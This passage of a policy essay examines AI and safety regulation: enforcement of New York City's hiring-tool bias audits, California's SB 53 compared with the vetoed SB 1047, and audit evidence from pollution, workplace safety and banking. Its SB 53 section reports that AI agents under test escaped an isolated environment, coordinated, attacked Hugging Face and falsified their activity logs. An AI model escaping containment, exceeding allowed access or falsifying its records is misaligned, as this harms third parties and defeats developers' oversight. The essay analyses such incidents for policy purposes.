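The law is therefore much harder to administer than it looks. Anyone with a web link can check for a posted audit, but finding out whether an employer must post one requires its records or interviews with its recruiters. An employer can also escape the law by rewriting its description of how it hires. One defence of this design is that an employer that really does give a tool less weight has reduced the tool's influence on who gets hired. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this, but would prefer a law that covers any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result.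 They also suggest a minimum ratio and a central public archive of audits.

### The state audits the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

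Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. They have not been proven, and they may not come from 17 different companies. State and city reviewers both examined published audits, so lack of access does not explain why the city found so few. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or the technical experts available in another city office.

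The sample probably understates the problem because the department took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits. Employers that ignored the law or wrongly exempted themselves could not appear on those lists.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The state's auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would have limits, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved. The Comptroller found that the department could investigate without a complaint but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to do so.

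The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified waiting for complaints. The resource argument is reasonable for a city agency with many other laws to enforce. The lack of evidence is a weak defense, because an agency that seldom looks for violations and misses most of the complaints will have little evidence of non-compliance.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, consult the city's technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The interviews and demonstrations would let it examine how employers actually hire, where before it had read documents. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints,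 or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who report these details, work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

### Whether the audits changed anything

There is little evidence that the law has changed hiring. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Wright and colleagues think the law works best this way, by making employers consider whether they need a tool at all. But nobody measured whether the employer's human recruiters were fairer than the tools. Neither their study nor the published accounts of the Comptroller's audit describe a vendor that corrected a biased tool because of an audit.

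Such corrections may have happened in private. But the law makes them less likely, since vendors have no duty to act and employers have no minimum ratio to reach. It also makes them hard to detect. Yearly audits could show a tool's ratio improving, but employers post them on separate websites and can take them down. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. A better ratio could therefore come from a different audit method.

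In 2026 the city gained more capacity to enforce the law, though publicly reported fines under it are still hard to find. The department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the early priorities it described were broader and included pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

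Other states have borrowed selectively from New York's approach. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that a Connecticut law taking effect in October 2027 requires employers to notify applicants about hiring tools but does not require bias audits. Earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers give the main reasons for an adverse decision. Lawmakers dropped that requirement, though not necessarily because it was hard to administer. Connecticut does let courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test that is missing from New York's law.

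Illinois regulates the harm more directly. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, regardless of how much weight they give the AI. That rule covers more of the causal chain than an audit does, but someone still has to discover the discrimination. Illinois also requires employers to disclose their use of AI, but as of June 2026 it had postponed the rules on what those notices must contain.

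## California's frontier AI law and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Employers in New York City decide for themselves whether the city's bias audit law covers their software. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), addresses much greater dangers, but it also relies on companies to judge whether an event is covered. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and a state official later testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

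State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The two bills cover similar models, so comparing them shows what California gave up. The legislative record also includes some of the reasons, which makes the comparison the clearest test of whether lawmakers chose duties because they were easy to check.

### What SB 53 requires

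SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above California's compute threshold. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have the most extensive duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, sets out the main duties.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Who receives the information |
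|---|---|---|
| Framework (large developers) | Publish and follow a policy on catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use | The public |
| Transparency report | Publish basic facts with each new model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | The public |
| Internal use (large developers) | Send summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their own | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
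| Incident report | Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | The same office, or an authority such as the police in the urgent cases |
| Whistleblowers | Let staff who work on serious risks report dangers without punishment | The Attorney General, federal authorities or managers |

A "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

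The duty to follow the framework is the strongest part of the law because it makes a voluntary policy enforceable. But the company decides what to promise, so a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied, while one that promises more and falls short can be fined.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines, which apply to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Checking whether a developer follows its framework often requires the developer's records, but SB 53 itself creates no right to see them or to inspect the developer.

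### How SB 1047 differed

Much of SB 1047 also concerned paperwork, but the bill tied that paperwork to duties to make models safer. The table draws on AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, under a plan detailed enough for others to check | Publish a plan of the company's own design and follow it |
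| Theft of model weights | Put reasonable protections in place before training | Describe the company's protections |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop the model promptly, even during training | No duty |
| Release | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026, with access to unredacted documents | No duty, but explain the use of outside assessors |
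| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for events that raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that have already caused serious harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees and contractors | Protect employees who work on serious risks |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have exceeded $10 million. That fine would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

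SB 1047 covered much more. It would have required companies to act on detection, theft, safeguards and response, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to describe what they do about each. SB 53 is stronger in one respect, because it requires regular reports on internal use.

The stronger bill, SB 1047, would have been harder to oversee in some ways and easier in others. A court might have struggled to say what "reasonable care" meant for a new technology. But the bill would also have required developers to write their plans so that a third party could readily tell whether they had followed them, to publish redacted audit reports, and to give the Attorney General the full versions on request. A yearly audit report would have made oversight easier for an official with a small staff.

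### Why the lighter duties won

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of its scope, not because it was hard to enforce. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether people used the model in high-risk settings. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

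His complaint about size is close to the charge of drift, because he faulted the bill for relying on a convenient number instead of the actual danger. Yet SB 53, the law he signed a year later, kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue threshold, which is also easy to check. Business groups objected that the law should focus on the risk from a model, not the size of its developer.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes the legislature made shortly before the final votes. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee says the bill's authors narrowed it "to address opposition concerns".

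Ease of administration appears to have mattered too. According to the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the audits would have started only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law also directs the state's technology department to favour definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. But a shortage of auditors doesn't justify dropping the audits altogether.

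Other changes made compliance harder to check. The July version required companies to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, while the final version requires them only to send confidential summaries to the state. Lawmakers would have kept the publication requirement if they had been choosing whatever was easiest to verify. Opponents' objections may better explain the changes. In their letter, they called quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary, warned that disclosure could expose trade secrets and sensitive information, and objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

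California chose an instrument with less coverage, but the record suggests it did so more because of industry opposition and uncertainty about the evidence than for officials' convenience. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, praised it for using disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also made the best case for writing existing practice into law, arguing that without legal duties, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Zhu found that most changes to voluntary commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, which supports this argument. However, SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes a justification.

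### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on those models left the environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get information that would help them in the test. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that about 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

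Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The law defines only four kinds of critical safety incident, and the published accounts of his testimony do not include a reason why the attack fell outside each one.

| Kind of incident | Whether the attack fits |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights, and this "results in death or bodily injury" | No, because the agents attacked another company and nobody reported an injury |
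| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The conduct fits, since this was a cyberattack without human oversight, but the known harm was far too small |
| "Loss of control" of a model "causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, showing "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

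The clause on loss of control doesn't cover the incident because it requires injury. It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups that investigated the attack, found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. If that counts as deceiving OpenAI, it must also have shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe for the clause to apply. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company was far less serious than 50 deaths. Others could argue that the clause was meant to cover warnings like hundreds of agents escaping a test and working together.

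An earlier draft of the bill, described in the committee's July 2025 analysis, would probably have covered the attack. In that version, loss of control counted if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", which could have included Hugging Face's costs. The deception clause did not require an increased risk of catastrophe. Amendments removed these broader terms about ten months before the incident.

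The emergency office defended the narrower wording. A spokesperson told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, that the state does not expect AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53. That is sensible, because an office that received a report of every stolen password would have trouble finding the important ones. But it does not explain why a law about losing control of AI should require an injury before a loss of control must be reported, since reports of near misses are most useful to a regulator before anyone has been hurt.

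The rest of SB 53 also barely covered the test. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, but giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. The law required OpenAI's framework to address internal use, and the company's confidential summaries may have addressed it too. But the public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let in outside investigators. They could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked.

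### Whether SB 1047 would have worked better

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's reporting provisions give him a good argument. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. No injury was required, but the event had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that this one did, much as it could dispute the deception clause in SB 53.

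Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the incident is more doubtful. The bill required developers to assess a model and add safeguards before using it for anything other than training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI was evaluating its models, so it could have claimed this exception, and a court would have had to decide whether the evaluation was reasonable. Before training began, developers also had to secure the model and be able to shut it down, so these duties would have covered the test. The bill also required developers to hire auditors from January 2026, but an audit might not have finished by July or found the flaw in the test environment.

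The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Wiener's. California would probably have had a better chance of getting a prompt report, and the Attorney General would have had a right to more documents, but nobody can show that the attack would not have happened.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

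This would move the law closer to the mechanism of risk, and it would apply even without an injury. It would be harder to administer, because an official cannot tell from a website whether a company is monitoring its experiments properly. A major developer's request for such a duty is some evidence against a steady drift towards paperwork, though the company was under heavy pressure at the time.

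OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a technology executive who argues that large companies can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said that its recent security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The harm to smaller rivals would depend on whether the new duties applied to all frontier developers or only to those above the revenue threshold. In either case, a rule can improve safety and also benefit the company that proposed it.

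### The allegation about missing risk tiers

Because SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks, outsiders can sometimes find a possible violation by comparing two public documents. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did this in September 2026 and claimed that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

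In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a tier from one to three for each. The Midas Project pointed out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. The cards instead used OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control.

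OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work on serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. The Midas Project's claim remains an allegation.

If the Midas Project has read the public documents correctly, there are two main possibilities. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. It could then have followed its framework, but it would still be unclear whether its system cards summarised the assessments adequately, as SB 53 requires. Or it may not have assigned the tiers at all, which would be harder to reconcile with the framework. An official could determine which happened from one internal document. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum fine for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

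Making companies publish their rules has a real advantage, since in this case a small nonprofit could find the discrepancy without special access. But making those rules enforceable also gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan and Forlini. If OpenAI had promised only to consider loss of control "as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had far less to complain about.

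### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, relying on much older law. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that endangers or interferes with the community at large.

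The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment, and realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. It also describes other attacks, including one on OpenAI's own systems.

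The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Without those details, the number does not show how serious the incidents were, and some might have been brief and harmless. Even if the figure is right, SB 53's clause on loss of control would not have required OpenAI to report any of them unless people were hurt.

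In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, but this does not settle whether OpenAI took enough care.

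The choice of law matters because it affects which remedies Bonta can seek. Boone reports that Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. SB 53 provides for fines when a developer breaks its duties, while SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek court orders. Nuisance law can address dangerous conduct directly, even if the company has filed every document on time. But it is much less precise, so a court may have to decide, after the harm has happened, what safe testing requires.

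### Whether safety statements can be enforced

Bonta's case against OpenAI depends partly on what the company told the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint calls these statements misleading and says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If OpenAI had said nothing about its safeguards, Bonta could still have argued that its testing endangered the public, but his case for deception would have been weaker.

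Published safety statements have therefore given prosecutors evidence to use, although no court has yet ruled that it is enough. A document that seems to do little when it first appears can still be useful later. It may not stop an agent from leaving a test environment, but it can help an official show what the company claimed to be doing, and perhaps what it knew it ought to do.

SB 53 is harder to credit with this. The complaint describes OpenAI's repeated assurances and warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks going back nearly a decade, and many of these came before the law. SB 53 may make such cases easier in future by requiring every large developer to publish a framework. But a company with careful lawyers can respond by making fewer and more cautious statements, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would predict.

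The lawsuit also shows why a published statement may not be enough. Bonta needs evidence from inside OpenAI to prove that its safeguards differed from its description of them. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General a right to see unredacted safety plans and audit reports, which might have avoided some of this dispute.

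### The European dispute over research

European officials face a similar question about whether their rules cover a model that is still in testing. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked the companies how they test and contain their models.

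Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption leaves the Commission with no authority over this testing. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it ran an isolated experiment, and the Commission could reply that the test stopped being isolated when the agents reached other people's computers. If the companies' interpretation prevails, European law will have much the same gap as California's, and companies may have the fewest duties during the most dangerous period of a model's development.

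### A law meant to gather evidence

The best defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to inform later rules, not to control AI by itself. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but people may be hurt if governments wait. SB 53 requires companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, so that lawmakers can write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as a foundation for future policy.

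This answers the complaint that SB 53 contains few limits on what companies may do. A legislature that does not know which safeguards work could easily require the wrong ones. SB 53 has also inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois added the yearly outside audits that California dropped, which is some evidence that a disclosure law can lead to a stronger law instead of substituting for one.

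Several contributors to the Carnegie report have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, co-led the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These connections bring useful experience and possible bias. The report openly discusses the law's weaknesses. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says California must strengthen independent assessment and ensure that governments receive enough information about serious incidents.

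The main difficulty with the defence is that a law meant to gather evidence has to do so when something important happens, and SB 53 did not require a report on the attack on Hugging Face. Much of what lawmakers know about the attack came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, the investigators it let in and the Attorney General's separate inquiry. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analysed the bill, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

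The emergency office may know more than the public does, because companies send it their assessments of internal use in confidence. From January 2027 it must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents that combines the details and removes the companies' names. The first report will leave out the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the law's first year, unless someone reported it voluntarily and the office chose to count it.

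## Audits and inspections measured in other industries

California's frontier AI law is less than a year old, and nobody has measured whether it has made anyone safer. Older industries have had similar duties for decades. In a few of them, economists have measured the pollution, injuries or bad loans as well as the paperwork. Testing whether such duties divert effort from reducing risk to producing paperwork requires comparing the two.

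### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do under New York City's bias audit law.

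Under rules that looked strict, auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

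Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings.
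4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. The table shows the results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys.

| Share of plants | Old system | New system |
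|---|---|---|
| Auditor reported a level just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers measured a level in that range | 19% | 14% |

The engineers' readings were widely scattered, so the cluster of auditors' readings just under the limit did not come from factories cleaning up exactly as much as the law requires. Under the old system, the engineers found 59% of plants over the limit, while auditors reported 7%. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests that auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring.

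Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors taking the new jobs.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For organic pollution in waste water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30, and plants that did not send their water on for treatment averaged 191. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

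The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They faced the greatest risk of punishment from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also introduced the reforms together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers.

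Both groups of auditors filled in the same standard form, so an official who checked only that each plant had submitted one would have seen no difference between the groups. The experiment shows that the same form can be nearly useless or quite useful, depending on who pays the auditor and whether anyone repeats the measurements. It doesn't show that audits are better than no audits.

### Random safety inspections in California

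Safety inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, which makes the effect of inspections hard to measure. Those workplaces are more dangerous than average, and their injury rates tend to fall after a bad year even if no inspector comes. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency also chose some sites in hazardous industries at random for inspection.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these sites with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no harm to employment, payroll or sales, although the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall.

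In testimony to Congress on the study, Levine (2012) said the decline in injuries lasted at least five years. He said the researchers had used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers must keep because inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order employers to fill them. An inspection can therefore raise the number of recorded injuries while reducing the real number. After federal regulators fined a few large plants for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

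AI incident reports could mislead in the same way. A developer that starts monitoring its agents properly will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't look, so it may appear more dangerous.

The study covered single-site firms with at least ten employees in one state. It cannot separate the effect of correcting a violation from that of the inspector's advice or of managers paying more attention. It does show that inspectors can reduce harm without waiting for complaints, which New York City has relied on to enforce its bias audit law.

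### Writing a plan

The Gujarat and California studies tested ways of checking on companies. A separate question is whether requiring a company to write a plan is enough to make it safer. This matters for AI because safety frameworks are largely plans.

During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would prevent pollution. Each plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures, but the laws did not require a particular reduction or method. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied about 31,000 plants and found that those required to plan reduced their toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution.

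This is the best evidence that a planning duty alone can reduce a hazard. A manager who has to trace where a solvent goes may discover that the factory is paying for chemicals that evaporate. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, writing the plan makes the hazard easier to control.

The main weakness is that plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution planning, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect changes in reporting rather than in pollution, and Gujarat's auditors show how large that problem can become. States that passed these laws may also have differed from other states in ways that affected pollution.

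The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a less encouraging result. The industry's American trade association started it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and years of falling public trust. Coglianese and Nash (2006) put it in the same broad category as legal planning requirements, because it tells companies how to manage their risks without setting a level of performance. Members had to adopt codes with more than 100 management practices, assess their own progress each year and have the chief executive sign the results, but no outsider had to check them.

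King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked the emissions of about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted by toxicity. The 130 firms that belonged to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, in 1990 tended to be dirtier than other firms of their size and type. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members.

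King and Lenox's study suggests that Responsible Care members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, but it does not show that the program made companies worse. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement between members and similar plants was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, and the study did not measure accidents, which several of the program's codes were meant to prevent.

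King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for protection. Membership made a careless company look careful, and the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The state planning laws, by contrast, also covered factories whose owners had no interest in looking responsible. This might explain the laws' better result, but the two studies used different samples and comparisons, so comparing them cannot settle the question.

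The programme later became stricter, so a weak voluntary scheme does not always prevent a stronger one. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that the banks can absorb losses. Rules introduced in the 2000s let banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models. A lower estimate reduces the capital required. Under a basic requirement of 8%, for example, a loan of €10 million needs €800,000 of capital at a risk weight of 100% and €400,000 at 50%.

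*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares loans under the old and new rules, which was possible because German banks moved to the new system in stages. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those that gained most from doing so underreported it most. An earlier version of the study found that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than other loans, even though the models gave them lower risk weights.

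Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky while using their models to report lower risk to the regulator. The models were supposed to make capital match risk more closely, so this is a clear case of decoupling. In a policy brief on the research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig recommend simpler and more transparent rules. A simple rule would miss some real differences between loans, but banks would have fewer ways to manipulate it.

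The study covers one country and one kind of risk, but it supports Karnofsky's worry about Anthropic's old safety policy. Under that policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a long pause. German banks faced much milder consequences for reporting high risk, and their estimates were still biased.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| | Who does the checking | Does anyone measure again? | Cost of a bad result | Outcome |
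|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | An auditor the plant hires | Hardly ever | Up to closure, but false reports hide violations | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, new system | An auditor paid from a central pool | Yes, 20% of readings | Up to closure | Less pollution |
| California inspections | A state inspector | The inspector looks directly | Fines and orders to fix hazards | 9.4% fewer injuries |
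| State planning laws | The plant itself | Plants report their own releases | None for missing the plan's goals | Larger falls in reported releases |
| Responsible Care | The company itself | No | No expulsions | No faster improvement than non-members |
| Bank risk models | The bank, under supervision | Later defaults reveal errors | More capital | Underreported risk |

The audit systems with the strongest results combine independent pay for auditors, repeat measurements and penalties. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor whom the plant could dismiss would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Accurate reports would have achieved little if the board had never punished anyone.

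The planning laws do not fit this pattern, since they worked with few of those safeguards. One possible reason is that plants risked little by reporting honestly. A factory that wrote down a wasteful process did not have to close it, and could save money by fixing it. In the old Gujarat audits and the bank models, the stakes were high and the people with the most to hide controlled what the regulator saw. If this is right, governments can use documents to help companies find problems or to decide whom to punish, but the second use requires an independent check. Five studies are too few to prove this explanation, especially since it was proposed after the results were known.

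### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Most testing of frontier AI fails the condition on pay, because developers run most of their own tests and usually choose the outsiders who run the rest. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are an exception, but they test only some models. Other industries have a similar problem. In 2013, in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor.

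Measurements should be easier to repeat for an AI model than for waste water, which flows away. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model, and an independent tester can run the same questions on it a month later. An official could choose 20% of the results in a system card at random and have a tester repeat them with the same model version and settings. This would work for refusal rates and benchmark scores, but not for a claim about what the company saw while monitoring internal use, because checking that requires the company's records.

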